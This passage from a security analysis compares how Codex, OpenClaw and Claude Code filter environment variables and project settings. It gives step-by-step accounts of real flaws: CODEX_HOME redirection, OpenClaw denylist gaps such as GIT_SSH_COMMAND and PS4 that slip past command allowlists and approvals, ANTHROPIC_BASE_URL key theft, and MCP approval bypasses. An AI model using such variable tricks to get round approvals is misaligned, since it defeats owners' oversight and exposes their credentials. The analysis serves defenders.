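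| `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, `DATABASE_URL` | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |

`TERM` and `LANG` are uncertain because OpenAI's description of `core` names only `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL` and `USER`, "among others." Vaughan includes `TERM`.

When turned on, the filter removes two of the twelve variables. Of the remaining ten, `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` and `DATABASE_URL` matter most, because they are dangerous even when set to the developer's ordinary values.

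Codex also protects credentials with a local sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says the sandbox blocks network access by default and lets commands write only in the active workspace. A command that reads `GITHUB_TOKEN` therefore has no direct way to send it to an attacker, which makes passing the full environment more defensible than it would be for an MCP server with open network access. But the command can still print the token into the conversation, and developers often need to allow network access to download packages or run tests. Once they do, a malicious package can read the token and send it away.

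### Filtering by name

Unlike glibc's list of exact names, a pattern such as `*KEY*` can match variables that did not exist when the programmer wrote it. A comment in docs.rs' *dirge-agent 0.1.0*, the source code of a small coding agent, gives this as the reason for using patterns, with a future `MISTRAL_API_KEY` as its example. The approach works as long as people give their secrets predictable names.

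Like Gemini CLI's patterns, the filter misses `DATABASE_URL` because the name doesn't suggest a password. Vaughan recommends excluding it, along with `REDIS_URL`, `PGPASSWORD`, a password manager's session variables and variables with the big cloud companies' prefixes. These exclusions are worth adding, but they cover only the names one person thought of, so a company that keeps a password in `BILLING_DSN` would have to add that itself.

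Codex's filter also removes variables that hold no secret. dirge-agent's programmer accepts losing a harmless variable such as `KEY_BINDINGS` because the alternative is leaking credentials. *Do not spam logs about skipped env var redactions* (goodspark, 2023) describes a similar false match in Buildkite, a service for automated builds that hides secrets in its logs. The pattern `*KEY*` matched `BUILDKITE_SSH_KEYSCAN`, which is only ever true or false. That mistake only filled the logs with warnings, whereas Codex's filter deletes the variables it matches, including `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM`, an on-off switch in a text-processing library.

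Deleting one variable can also break the others in its group. Git accepts settings through numbered pairs of variables, such as `GIT_CONFIG_KEY_0` and `GIT_CONFIG_VALUE_0`, and another variable gives the number of pairs. The filter removes the key variables but leaves the values and the count, so Git stops with a missing-key error.

A more common difficulty is that the command needs the secret. GitHub's command-line tool, for instance, may need `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and the name filter has no field for exceptions. The developer can put the token back with `set`, but `set` takes literal values, so this leaves a copy of the token in the configuration file. The developer can instead turn the filter off for all variables and write an allowlist, but many people will probably turn it off without writing the list. A field for exceptions, like the exemption Gemini CLI makes for variables in a server's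 `env` block, would remove much of the temptation to do so.

### Variables that come back

The policy determines the environment a shell starts with, but the shell may then add to it. A login shell runs the developer's start-up files, such as `~/.profile`, where many developers export their tokens. If one of these files contains a line like `export GITHUB_TOKEN=...`, the shell sets the token again after Codex has removed it. This can happen under `core` as well as `all`.

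Codex lets its shell tools use login shells by default, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. OpenAI describes `allow_login_shell = false` as optional hardening. It seems closer to a requirement for anyone relying on the environment policy to hide credentials, unless the login shell's start-up files contain no secrets. Disabling login shells can break tools that depend on those files to set up `PATH`.

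Codex can also leave a copy of the variables on disk, because it takes a snapshot of the shell environment to speed up repeated commands. The *Configuration Reference* listed this feature, `shell_snapshot`, as stable and on by default in spring 2026. In July, Vaughan reported that the snapshots store API keys in plain text.

Writing a key to a file makes it available to more programs for longer. A variable normally disappears when the processes holding it exit, while a file can remain after the session and end up in a backup. A program the developer starts later, outside Codex, may be able to read the file without having inherited the variable. Vaughan recommends starting commands from `core` with a long list of exclusions to keep the agent from using the stored credentials, but limiting what a command inherits doesn't remove a key that is already in a file.

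In September 2026 OpenAI's sample configuration still listed `shell_snapshot` only as an on-off switch, with no option to leave secrets out. Nothing in it indicated that the contents of the snapshots had changed. A developer with credentials in the shell can set `shell_snapshot = false` under `[features]`, though this makes Codex somewhat slower, and should also delete old snapshots, since turning the feature off may not remove them.

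### Redirecting CODEX_HOME

The environment policy filters what Codex passes to commands, but a flaw from 2025 worked by changing a variable that Codex itself reads. That variable, `CODEX_HOME`, sets the directory where Codex keeps its state. The default is `~/.codex`, which OpenAI says usually contains the configuration file, the command history and, if the developer stores credentials in a file, the login details.

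Researchers at the security company Check Point found that a project could change this variable through a `.env` file, a common place for a project's own settings. The public catalogue of security flaws lists the problem as CVE-2025-61260. An attack went like this:

1. The attacker publishes a project containing a `.env` file with the line `CODEX_HOME=./.codex`, and a configuration file in the project's `.codex` directory.
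2. The configuration file defines an MCP server, but the command that is supposed to start the server is the attacker's own.
3. A developer downloads the project and starts Codex in it. Codex reads the `.env` file and takes the attacker's directory for the developer's own.
4. Codex starts the "server" at launch and so runs the attacker's command as the developer, without asking for approval.

Codex version 0.23.0, released in August 2025, fixed the flaw by preventing a project's `.env` file from redirecting `CODEX_HOME` in this way.

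This is the integrity danger that setuid stripping was built to prevent, and it closely resembles the `nologin` attack, in which an SSH server read variables from a file the user could write. No setting of `shell_environment_policy` would have prevented it, because the damage happened before the model requested any command. A list of loader variables would not have helped either, because `CODEX_HOME` is dangerous only to Codex. Codex's developers were therefore best placed to notice that a stranger's file should not be able to set it.

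Projects can still supply settings openly, through `.codex/config.toml`. Codex reads that file only if the developer has marked the project as trusted. Even then, it ignores nine keys, including those that change where it sends model requests. A later section discusses that danger in Claude Code. This denylist omits `mcp_servers` and `shell_environment_policy`, so, as documented, a trusted project can name programs to start and loosen the policy on environment variables. Trusting a project is therefore close to agreeing to run its code, and much of the security depends on the prompt that asks for trust.

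Codex also has to stop the commands it runs from changing these settings for the next launch. By default, the sandbox makes an existing `.codex` directory read-only, even where commands may write to the rest of the project. OpenAI's description doesn't cover whether a command could create the directory if it doesn't exist.

### Secrets in Codex cloud

Codex can also work in a container on OpenAI's servers, where it inherits nothing from the developer's shell. The developer chooses which secrets to supply. Setup scripts can use those secrets and the network to install what the project needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which has no internet access unless the developer enables it.

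This avoids guessing from a variable's name whether it is secret. If the developer enters `DATABASE_URL` as a secret, Codex cloud removes it even though its name contains none of the three suspicious words. If the agent later reads a web page or code comment containing an instruction to print its credentials, those variables are no longer there. Similarly, a careful setuid program finishes its privileged work and gives up its privileges before running anything for the user.

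The drawback is that the agent cannot use the secrets either, so it cannot log in to a test database or a private service with a credential that existed only during setup. The setup script has to do any work that needs such access, or the developer has to keep the credential available in the second phase, which removes the protection.

Secrets are still exposed during setup, because setup scripts have access to both the secrets and the network. A dependency that runs hostile code during installation can send the secrets to an attacker before the agent starts. A setup script can also save a secret by accident, for example by writing an access token into a package manager's configuration file. That copy would remain after the environment variable is removed, so the script should delete any such file before it finishes.

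## OpenClaw's denylist and its repeated gaps

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. It runs shell commands, and the model can set environment variables for each command it requests. OpenClaw blocks dangerous variables with a denylist, as glibc does for setuid programs. Between late February and early June 2026, at least eleven releases fixed this filtering, usually because the list was missing a variable.

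### From the loader to language runtimes

OpenClaw's main process, the gateway, connects the model to the chat services. It can run a command itself or send it to a node, another device the owner has paired with the gateway. The command inherits the environment of the process that starts it. OpenClaw then adds any variables from the request's `env` field. The *Exec tool* page of OpenClaw's documentation calls these variables overrides.

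By February 2026 the gateway blocked overrides of sixteen named environment variables, five of them loader variables such as `LD_PRELOAD`. Shortly after the release of 30 January, OpenClaw also blocked the prefixes `LD_` and `DYLD_`, which cover the loader variables of Linux and macOS. Blocking by prefix is broader than glibc's list of exact names.

Half of the sixteen names configured a shell or a language runtime (the program that runs code in a language such as Python). They included `NODE_OPTIONS`, `PYTHONPATH` and its Ruby and Perl counterparts, and `BASH_ENV`, which names a script that bash runs before a command. Like `LD_PRELOAD`, any of them can load an attacker's code into a program the user trusts. glibc's list has none of these names because glibc doesn't use them, a gap Felker had warned about.

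The check rejected only the names on its list and accepted all others, although a comment in the code labelled it "Fail Closed," a term for systems that reject anything they cannot evaluate.

Other parts of OpenClaw had their own lists. The program that runs commands on a node blocked six variable names, and the macOS app contained two copies of a list of seven. Skills, add-on packages that teach the agent a task, had a list of four. Only the gateway's list included `BASH_ENV`. In release 2026.2.21, OpenClaw's *fix(security): block startup-file env injection across host execution paths* replaced these lists with a shared one of thirteen names and three prefixes. It also made nodes remove the listed names from the inherited environment. Previously, nodes had checked only overrides.

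### Approved commands and unreviewed variables

An owner can restrict OpenClaw to an allowlist of programs, or require a person to approve anything that isn't on it. A flaw fixed in March 2026 allowed a caller to get around both restrictions. OSV's *GHSA-j425-whc4-4jgc* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains the cause. With Git as the example, it worked like this:

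1. The caller asks to run an ordinary command such as `git fetch` and supplies `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` as an override.
2. OpenClaw checks the program and its arguments. Git is on the owner's allowlist, so the command passes.
3. OpenClaw filters the overrides. `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` is not on the denylist, so it goes into the command's environment.
4. Git reads the variable and runs the program it names in place of `ssh`.

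The approval covered the command line, but Git's behavior also depended on an environment variable that nobody had reviewed. OpenClaw denied commands by default but allowed variables by default, so a variable could undermine the owner's strict rule for commands. The same problem affected `GIT_CONFIG_*` and `NPM_CONFIG_*`, which supply settings to Git and to npm, the JavaScript package manager.

The fix blocked these names only as overrides. If the owner has set `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` in the environment OpenClaw starts from, Git still receives it.

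About two weeks earlier, the developers had handled a similar flaw more strictly. Bash can print each command before running it, prefixed with the text in `PS4`. If that text contains a command, bash runs it. According to OSV's *GHSA-2fgq-7j6h-9rm4* (2026), a caller could use `SHELLOPTS` to turn on this tracing and `PS4` to run an extra command before an allowlisted one.

OpenClaw's *fix(security): block shell env allowlist bypass in system.run* added both names to the denylist and introduced an allowlist. When a request on a node or in the macOS app starts a shell with a command to run, as in `bash -c`, OpenClaw accepts only eight overrides, which affect language and the appearance of text: `TERM`, `LANG`, `LC_ALL`, `LC_CTYPE`, `LC_MESSAGES`, `COLORTERM`, `NO_COLOR` and `FORCE_COLOR`.

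The denylist still applied to commands that did not start a shell this way, so a direct request for `git` could still include `GIT_SSH_COMMAND`. If the developers had applied the eight-name list to every override, they would have blocked the Git flaw two weeks before they fixed it. They would also have blocked every override named in the advisories that followed, without having to anticipate those names.

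Another approach is to include the variables in the approval. By April, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an approval on a node covered a specific working directory, the exact arguments and any environment variables in the request. This prevents someone from getting approval for one environment and using another. It helps less if the approver doesn't know what a variable such as `GIT_TEMPLATE_DIR` does.

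By late November, OpenClaw's documentation also described a mode in which a second model reviews commands that aren't on the allowlist. If a command passes OpenClaw's other checks but sets variables through the `env` program, OpenClaw skips that reviewer and asks a person.

### Eleven releases in fifteen weeks

OpenClaw numbers its releases by date, give or take a day, so the version numbers in this table show how quickly the fixes followed each other.

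| Release | What the fix covered | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.21 | `BASH_ENV` and `ENV` on all routes; variables such as `NODE_OPTIONS` from skill settings | Run a script or load a file before the command |
| 2026.2.22 | `SHELLOPTS`, `PS4`; `HOME` and `ZDOTDIR` as overrides | Run extra commands, or make a shell read other start-up files |
| 2026.3.7 | `GIT_SSH_COMMAND`, `GIT_CONFIG_*`, `NPM_CONFIG_*`, editor and pager variables | Replace a helper program or its settings |
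| March code changes | `JAVA_TOOL_OPTIONS`, `MAVEN_OPTS`, `GRADLE_OPTS`, `DOTNET_STARTUP_HOOKS`, `PYTHONBREAKPOINT`, `GLIBC_TUNABLES` and others | Load code into Java, .NET or Python programs, or change glibc's settings |
| 2026.3.22 | Package-manager and registry variables | Make an install command download hostile packages |
| 2026.3.28 | `GIT_TEMPLATE_DIR`, `AWS_CONFIG_FILE` | Supply files for new Git repositories, or settings for Amazon's cloud tool |
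| 2026.3.31 | `CC`, `CXX`, `CARGO_BUILD_RUSTC`, `CMAKE_C_COMPILER`; proxy, encryption and Docker variables | Replace the compiler, or redirect network traffic |
| 2026.4.8 | `RUSTC_WRAPPER`, `CARGO_BUILD_RUSTC_WRAPPER`, `MAKEFLAGS`, `HGRCPATH` | Run another program during a build, or change the settings of the Mercurial version-control tool |
| 2026.4.10 | `VIMINIT`, `EXINIT`, `LUA_INIT`, `HOSTALIASES` | Run commands when an editor or Lua starts, or redirect network names |
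| 2026.4.20 | No new names; the list now also covers MCP server settings in a project | Load code into an MCP server |
| 2026.5.26 | Two variables that control Node.js | Influence a Node.js program or where it writes test-coverage data |
| 2026.6.6 | More interpreter variables, and those of rustup, which manages Rust compilers | Run code when those programs start |

Going by the version numbers, the first and last releases were 105 days apart, with a fix about every ten days on average. The longest interval was 36 days, from 20 April to 26 May. Nine of the eleven releases added names that were missing from the shared list.

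Some of the missing names were closely related to names already on the list. Rapid7, a security company, lists `CARGO_BUILD_RUSTC`, which tells Rust's build tool Cargo which compiler to use, among the compiler variables missing before release 2026.3.31. Eight days later, judging by the version numbers, OpenClaw had to block `CARGO_BUILD_RUSTC_WRAPPER`, which names a program to run in front of that compiler. GitLab's *GHSA-7437-7hg8-frrw* (2026) places this second gap in the same class as an earlier OpenClaw flaw.

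One issue report also needed two fixes. OpenClaw's *fix(security): block JVM, Python, and .NET env injection vectors* closed it by adding five variable names to the denylist, including three for Java. On 18 March, Demczuk (2026) closed it again in *fix(security): block build-tool and glibc env injection vectors in host exec sandbox* by adding seven more, because build tools such as Maven and Gradle read Java options from their own variables.

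The developers could have copied two of the missing names, `GLIBC_TUNABLES` and `HOSTALIASES`, from glibc's list, but OpenClaw added them only in March and April 2026. Of the twelve names on glibc's older list that do not begin with `LD_`, OpenClaw's first shared list had only `GCONV_PATH`. Many of the others matter mainly when a program has more privilege than its caller, which isn't the case here. `HOSTALIASES` is useful to an attacker even without that difference in privilege, because it can send an ordinary program to the wrong machine.

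However, most of the names could not have come from glibc's list. glibc's developers maintain a list for one library whose code they know, and they still overlooked `LD_HWCAP_MASK` for eighteen years. OpenClaw's developers are trying to list the dangerous variables of every tool a programmer might install, and those tools' developers have no reason to tell the OpenClaw project about new ones. telnetd's denylist failed the same way when `login` began to use `CREDENTIALS_DIRECTORY`.

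Two of the repairs concerned where OpenClaw applied the list. According to OSV's *GHSA-39pp-xp36-q6mg* (2026), the gateway did not apply the shared rules consistently before release 2026.3.22, so blocked or malformed names could get through. Corgea's *MCP stdio server env could load dangerous startup variables from workspace config* describes how a project's MCP settings could pass `LD_PRELOAD`, which OpenClaw had been blocking elsewhere for months. An allowlist would have failed in both cases, as with FreeBSD's telnetd.

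The most recent advisory of this kind appears to be OSV's *CVE-2026-62203* (2026), published on 17 July, about the rustup variables fixed in June. The denylist may have caught up with the tools that researchers were testing, or the researchers may have moved on to other parts of OpenClaw. OpenClaw still used the same method in late November, merging overrides into the inherited environment and rejecting those on its denylist.

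### Who set the variable

After the March fix, OpenClaw had one list of variable names to remove wherever they came from and another of names to refuse only as overrides. The second list is necessary for variables like `HOME`. Almost every program needs the owner's `HOME`, but someone who can replace it can choose which start-up files a shell reads. Replacing `ZDOTDIR` has the same effect in the zsh shell. Miggo's *GHSA-5h2c-8v84-qpvr* describes how a value from OpenClaw's settings could influence a shell that OpenClaw started to collect the owner's variables.

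The table shows the results of applying the two lists to the sample environment on a node running release 2026.3.7. The first column of results covers the case where the variables were already in the node's environment, and the other two cover the case where they arrived with a request.

| Variable | Inherited | Override for a direct command | Override for `bash -c` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `TERM`, `LANG` | Kept | Kept | Kept |
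| `PATH`, `HOME` | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| `LD_PRELOAD`, `PYTHONPATH` | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, `DATABASE_URL` | Kept | Kept | Dropped |

A command therefore inherits ten of the twelve variables, including all four that hold credentials or give access to them. The denylist was written to protect integrity, but even there it had an obvious gap in that release, because a caller could include their own `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` in a request to start Claude Code directly.

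OpenClaw could not safely trust everything inherited and filter only overrides, the simpler approach Solar Designer suggested for telnetd, because it copied values from other sources into the gateway's own environment. According to OSV's *GHSA-82g8-464f-2mv7* (2026), it copied variables from a skill's settings without checking them against the denylist. A skill's `NODE_OPTIONS` then looked the same as one the owner had exported in a shell, and every later command could inherit it.

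Release 2026.2.21 checks such values before they enter the gateway's environment. If a skill declares that it needs a secret, OpenClaw allows a variable with a secret-looking name, but it refuses `BASH_ENV` even if the skill declares it.

Environment variables can also come from a project. GCVE's *GHSA-CCWH-WWPP-6WG5* (2026), on the Node.js flaw fixed in May, classes a project's `.env` file, along with overrides and skill settings, as less trusted than the owner. A stranger who wrote the project can choose the values in that file without influencing the model.

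Filtering the environment variables of a project's MCP server gives limited protection, because the settings that supply them normally also name the command to start. An attacker who controls both can name a hostile program. The filter helps when the owner has checked the command and recognized the server but overlooked the variables.

### How serious the gaps were

OpenClaw's maintainers rated several of these flaws as medium severity because of how OpenClaw defines a trusted user. In March 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Policy* allowed one trusted operator per gateway and treated anyone who logged in to the gateway or could edit OpenClaw's settings as that operator. A caller who can use `system.run`, the request that runs a command on a node, can already execute programs, so the maintainers did not think the `PS4` flaw crossed a separate trust boundary. They still called it a real bypass of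 the allowlist's intended function.

The policy calls the model "not a trusted principal" because text from a web page or message can manipulate it. The policy treats this manipulation, known as prompt injection, as out of scope unless it gets past one of OpenClaw's security boundaries. It counts approvals among those boundaries, yet elsewhere calls them guardrails against accidental commands. If a manipulated model uses an environment variable to get around an approval, that is a vulnerability under the first description but much less clearly one under the second.

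The severity scores for these gaps vary. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32076 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) gives the gap for `GIT_TEMPLATE_DIR` and `AWS_CONFIG_FILE` 4.9 out of 10. Averlon's *GHSA-j7p2-qcwm-94v4* gives the package-manager gap 9.7. In both cases the attacker needed an approved request and a variable missing from the denylist, and could then run hostile code. Much of the difference between medium and critical probably reflects what each scorer assumed about the attacker. Replacing a package source may also be easier to exploit, but that would explain little of the difference.

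These gaps made little difference to owners who kept the default settings, which let OpenClaw run commands on the owner's machine without a sandbox or approval. With those settings, a manipulated model can request a hostile command directly, without hiding it in `GIT_SSH_COMMAND`.

The gaps mattered most to owners who had turned on an allowlist or approvals because they did not trust the model. They had accepted interruptions and blocked commands to control what could run, and a variable missing from the denylist took that control away. A "medium" rating seems too low for these owners. Rapid7's description of the compiler flaw fits their situation better, because in it the model itself is the untrusted party choosing `CC`.

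Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, makes a broader argument in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* that OpenClaw has no enforceable boundary between untrusted content and its powerful tools. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* partly concedes the point, stating that approvals "do not semantically model every runtime/interpreter loader path." It tells owners who need a strong boundary to use sandboxing and separate machines.

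### Does a denylist keep developer tools working?

The usual defence of a denylist is that programmers' tools depend on too many variables for anyone to list the safe ones. The alternative, an allowlist, is hard to use when its exceptions don't work. In *shell_exec only receives HOME/PATH/PWD in Docker*, shmakes reported that commands run by OpenFang, another agent, received only HOME, PATH and PWD, although the container had many more variables and the user had configured OpenFang to pass some of them.

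But this defence applies mainly to inherited variables. The owner set those, often years ago, and may not remember which tools need them. An override is a value the caller picks for one command. If OpenClaw refuses it with a clear error, the model can try another way, such as a command-line option that an approver would see. OpenClaw's gateway already refused to run a command with a forbidden variable and reported the variable's name. Reporting the error avoids the silent slowdowns that Codex users had when Codex stripped loader variables.

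OpenClaw's denylist has also begun to break tools. Demczuk's change removes `MAVEN_OPTS` and `GRADLE_OPTS` even when they come from the owner's environment. Java developers commonly use them to give large builds more memory, and those builds may fail without them. `NODE_OPTIONS` has a similar everyday use. The inherited values are usually harmless, so removing them disrupts ordinary work for a small gain in security.

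OpenClaw's denylist blocked `GIT_PAGER=cat`, a harmless override, because a pager variable names a program to run. Git normally shows long output one screen at a time and waits for a key, which can leave an agent's command stuck. Setting `GIT_PAGER=cat` is a common fix because it prints everything at once. OpenClaw's documentation now describes a special rule for `GIT_PAGER` and `PAGER`. If the override is exactly `cat` or empty, OpenClaw passes an empty value, which turns paging off without running any program. It still blocks every other pager and all overrides of `MANPAGER`.

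Each new name on the denylist can require another exception like this, and a dangerous variable that isn't listed yet still gets through until someone reports it. For inherited variables, the denylist is a defensible compromise, though it would be better to leave the owner's `MAVEN_OPTS` alone. For overrides, the eight-name allowlist is a better default. OpenClaw could ask the owner about any other variable and show its full value next to the command. That would interrupt some builds, but only for owners who have already chosen to be asked about commands.

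## Claude Code and the settings it reads from a project

OpenClaw's filter mostly deals with variables that arrive with a request, whereas many of the variables in Claude Code come from a file. A project can include a settings file that sets environment variables for everyone who starts Claude Code there and names programs to run. Claude Code refuses a few of these settings outright, but for most of them it relies on asking the developer whether they trust the folder. In 2025, researchers found that a project could have the developer's API key sent to an attacker before the developer had answered.

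### What Claude Code reads at start

Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* describes four kinds of settings file. Claude Code also reads instructions, tool definitions and definitions of subagents, which are other agents it can start.

| What it reads | Where | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Managed settings | A system file, a device-management policy or Anthropic's admin console | The developer's organisation |
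| User settings | `~/.claude/settings.json` | The developer |
| Shared project settings | `.claude/settings.json` in the project | Anyone who can commit to the repository |
| Local project settings | `.claude/settings.local.json` | The developer, for one project |
| Instructions | `CLAUDE.md` files | The project's contributors, or the developer |
| MCP servers | `.mcp.json` in the project, or `~/.claude.json` | The same |
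| Subagents | `.claude/agents/` in the project, or `~/.claude/agents/` | The same |

Settings files can contain shell commands as well as preferences. Some of these commands are hooks, which Claude Code runs at fixed points, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, any settings file can also contain `apiKeyHelper`, a command whose output becomes the credential for model requests, or `statusLine`, a command that displays a line of information below the prompt.

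`CLAUDE.md` contains text for the model, such as how to run the tests. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that this text affects what the model tries to do, but the harness controls which actions are allowed.

Claude Code looks for instruction files and subagents in the working directory and the directories above it. It reads hooks and most other shared settings only from the working directory's `.claude` folder. If a developer gives it access to a second directory with `--add-dir`, it can read and edit files there but ignores most of that directory's configuration. This rule is sensible because a developer who wants an agent to look at a folder may not want the folder's files to configure the agent.

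### Project settings outrank personal ones

When two sources set the same key, Claude Code uses the value from the highest source in this order:

1. Managed settings
2. Settings passed on the command line with `--settings`
3. Local project settings
4. Shared project settings
5. User settings

A project's settings file, which a stranger may have written, overrides the developer's own user settings. For example, Anthropic warns that turning off hooks in the user settings isn't enough to protect a run in an unfamiliar repository, because the project's settings can turn them back on. The developer has to turn them off on the command line.

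The `env` block, which sets environment variables in a settings file, is similarly powerful. Claude Code writes its values into its own process environment, replacing those inherited from the shell, according to its *Environment Variables* page. If a developer exports a carefully chosen `PATH` and the project sets another, Claude Code uses the project's. A settings file cannot remove a variable, only set it to an empty string, which child processes then inherit.

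Anthropic says these variables stay in effect when the developer moves a session to another directory with the `/cd` command. Claude Code applies the new project's variables on top of them. A `PYTHONPATH` from the first project would then reach commands run in the second.

For some settings, Claude Code accepts a project's value only if it makes things stricter. A repository can disable but not enable automatic connection to Remote Control, which lets the developer steer a session from another device. Similarly, a permission rule that denies an action overrides one that allows it, whichever files the rules come from. This approach is safer than a plain order of precedence and needs no list of dangerous names. But it only works for settings whose values can be ranked by strictness, which isn't possible for `PATH`.

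### What waits for trust

When someone starts an interactive session in an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. The answer matters for some settings and not for others:

| Treatment of a project's setting | Examples |
|---|---|
| Applies at once | Rules that deny an action or require approval for it |
| Waits for trust | Rules that allow an action, access to further directories, most `env` values, `apiKeyHelper` |
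| Has its own approval prompt | MCP servers in `.mcp.json` |
| Never applies | The mode that skips permission prompts, the labels in the model menu, most variables that control where telemetry goes |

The ban on skipping permission prompts is fairly recent. Before version 2.1.257, a project could turn that mode on.

Local project settings sit in the project directory but normally belong to the developer. Claude Code applies their allow rules without the trust step unless Git tracks the file or `.claude` is a symbolic link, in which case it treats the file as the repository's. It has to run Git to check whether the file is tracked, and does so only after the developer has trusted the folder or a suitable parent, probably because Git can itself run programs named in a repository's configuration.

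Claude Code stores the trust decision for a repository under the path of its root, and the decision covers everything inside except nested repositories. As Anthropic describes it, the record consists of a path and an approval, so it presumably still holds after `git pull` brings in a different settings file. Claude Code also watches its settings files and applies most changes without a restart. A developer who checks out a contributor's branch to review it during a session may therefore load that branch's hooks and variables under a decision made months earlier.

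### The ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL flaw

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, showed how an attacker could steal an API key through a project that sets `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the address where Claude Code sends its model requests. They work at Check Point, which also found the `CODEX_HOME` flaw.

They had not set out to steal a key this way. They wanted to watch Claude Code's traffic, so they set the variable in a project's settings and pointed it at mitmproxy, a program that intercepts web requests. Requests appeared before they had touched the trust dialog, and each one carried their full API key in plain text. An attack needed only these steps:

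1. The attacker publishes a repository whose `.claude/settings.json` sets `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to the attacker's server.
2. A developer clones the repository and types `claude`.
3. Claude Code reads the file and sends its start-up requests, which include file names and recent commit messages, to that address.
4. The attacker takes the key from the request headers, whatever the developer then answers in the dialog.

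If one developer's mistake lets someone steal a key, the thief could get the whole team's files as well as run up a bill. Keys can belong to a workspace, a shared area in Anthropic's developer console where a team's files are visible to every key. Anthropic's file service does not return uploaded files, but it does return files that Claude's code-execution tool created. The researchers asked Claude to copy an uploaded file, then downloaded the copy.

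Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025 and says Anthropic fixed it on 28 December. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected. When Anthropic published the flaw on 21 January 2026, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) recorded no known exploitation. Claude Code now waits for the developer's answer before sending any requests to the model.

### Comparison with LD_LIBRARY_PATH

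`LD_LIBRARY_PATH` sets where the dynamic loader looks for libraries, just as `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` sets where the harness looks for the model. In both cases the program is genuine and works as designed, but an attacker only has to supply a location to make it fetch something it depends on from the wrong place.

A false library runs code inside the program as soon as the loader loads it, whereas a false model server first receives the key and the conversation. The attacker can steal the key without sending a reply. If the session continues, the server can also send replies that request commands, but the harness still applies its permission rules to those requests, so the attacker does not automatically get to run code.

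Claude Code used the address before asking the developer, which was the wrong order. The loader checks AT_SECURE to determine whether to distrust the caller before it decides how to treat `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`. A list of forbidden names would not have helped if Claude Code had checked it only after using the address. glibc had a similar flaw in how it handled `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` in static setuid programs.

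The fix corrected the order, but a trusted project can still set the variable, whereas a setuid program always ignores the caller's `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`. Codex is stricter because it ignores a project's settings for the model's address even after the developer trusts the project.

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends changing the address to send requests through a proxy that adds the credential, and companies use gateways to control costs and keep records. In both cases, the developer or the organisation can set the address in their own settings, so the repository doesn't need to choose it. Codex's rule therefore seems better. It is also odd that Claude Code stops a repository from relabelling the model menu but lets a trusted repository choose which server the model's responses come from.

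Since version 2.1.285, an organisation's administrators can close this gap by listing the services through which Claude Code may reach a model. If the list includes custom addresses, Claude Code accepts one only when it matches the address in the administrator's settings. This allowlist checks the value as well as the name, but it does not protect developers whose machines have no managed settings.

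### After the developer trusts the folder

As with Codex, trusting a folder in Claude Code is close to agreeing to run the project's code. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) demonstrates this with a settings file that puts the project's `bin` directory at the front of `PATH`. At start-up, Claude Code runs `git` without a full path to learn about the repository, so it finds the project's `bin/git` first. In the demonstration, this fake `git` wrote a line to a log and then called the real one, and Claude Code carried on as normal. The fake `git` ran without any reply from the model or request for approval.

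This attack works like Bishop's `printfile` attack, except that a settings file, rather than the caller's shell, sets the environment. An attacker can use `BASH_ENV`, `NODE_OPTIONS` or `PYTHONPATH` in a similar way the next time bash, Node.js or Python runs.

Hooks are a more open way to run code. In July 2025 Donenfeld and Vanunu tested a project with a hook that opened the Calculator app at the start of a session. Under the trust dialog's wording at the time, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission," so they expected another prompt. But the Calculator opened as soon as they clicked to proceed. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning. Codex goes further and prompts the developer to approve each hook's exact definition, and again if it changes. This approval doesn't cover changes to a script that the hook calls.

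MCP servers from a project have their own approval prompt, but projects have repeatedly found ways past it:

- **September 2025:** Donenfeld and Vanunu reported that a project's settings could approve the project's own servers. Their test command ran before they could read the trust dialog, and the Calculator opened on top of it. Anthropic fixed this within three weeks.
- **May 2026:** Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reported that a project's settings could still do this once the developer had accepted the folder. The company, which sells AI security services, found that Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI could also start a project's servers as soon as the user trusted the folder.

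If trusting a folder means agreeing to run its code, the second case gives an attacker little extra, because they could use a hook instead. Adversa AI reasonably objects that the dialog is generic. Few people who click "Yes, I trust this folder" will expect a server to start with access to their other projects. A second prompt is also pointless if a file in the repository can count as the developer's answer to it.

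Anthropic has changed the dialog to list the allow rules and extra directories that a folder would grant, and the version shown after `/cd` also lists hooks and helper commands. Anthropic's description of these lists doesn't mention environment variables, although a `PATH` value can cause a program to run, just as a hook can. For unfamiliar code, using a disposable environment with no valuable credentials, as Datadog advises, is more dependable than reading the settings, because a reviewer who misses a single dangerous line can leave an attacker a way in.

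### Runs without a trust dialog

Claude Code does not show the trust dialog when a script runs it with `claude -p`, which takes a prompt and exits when the work is done. Nor does it show the dialog in programs built with the Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for running Claude Code inside other software. Adversa AI notes that Anthropic's official GitHub action runs this way by default, so a stranger's pull request can cause a project's MCP servers to start with nobody present to refuse.

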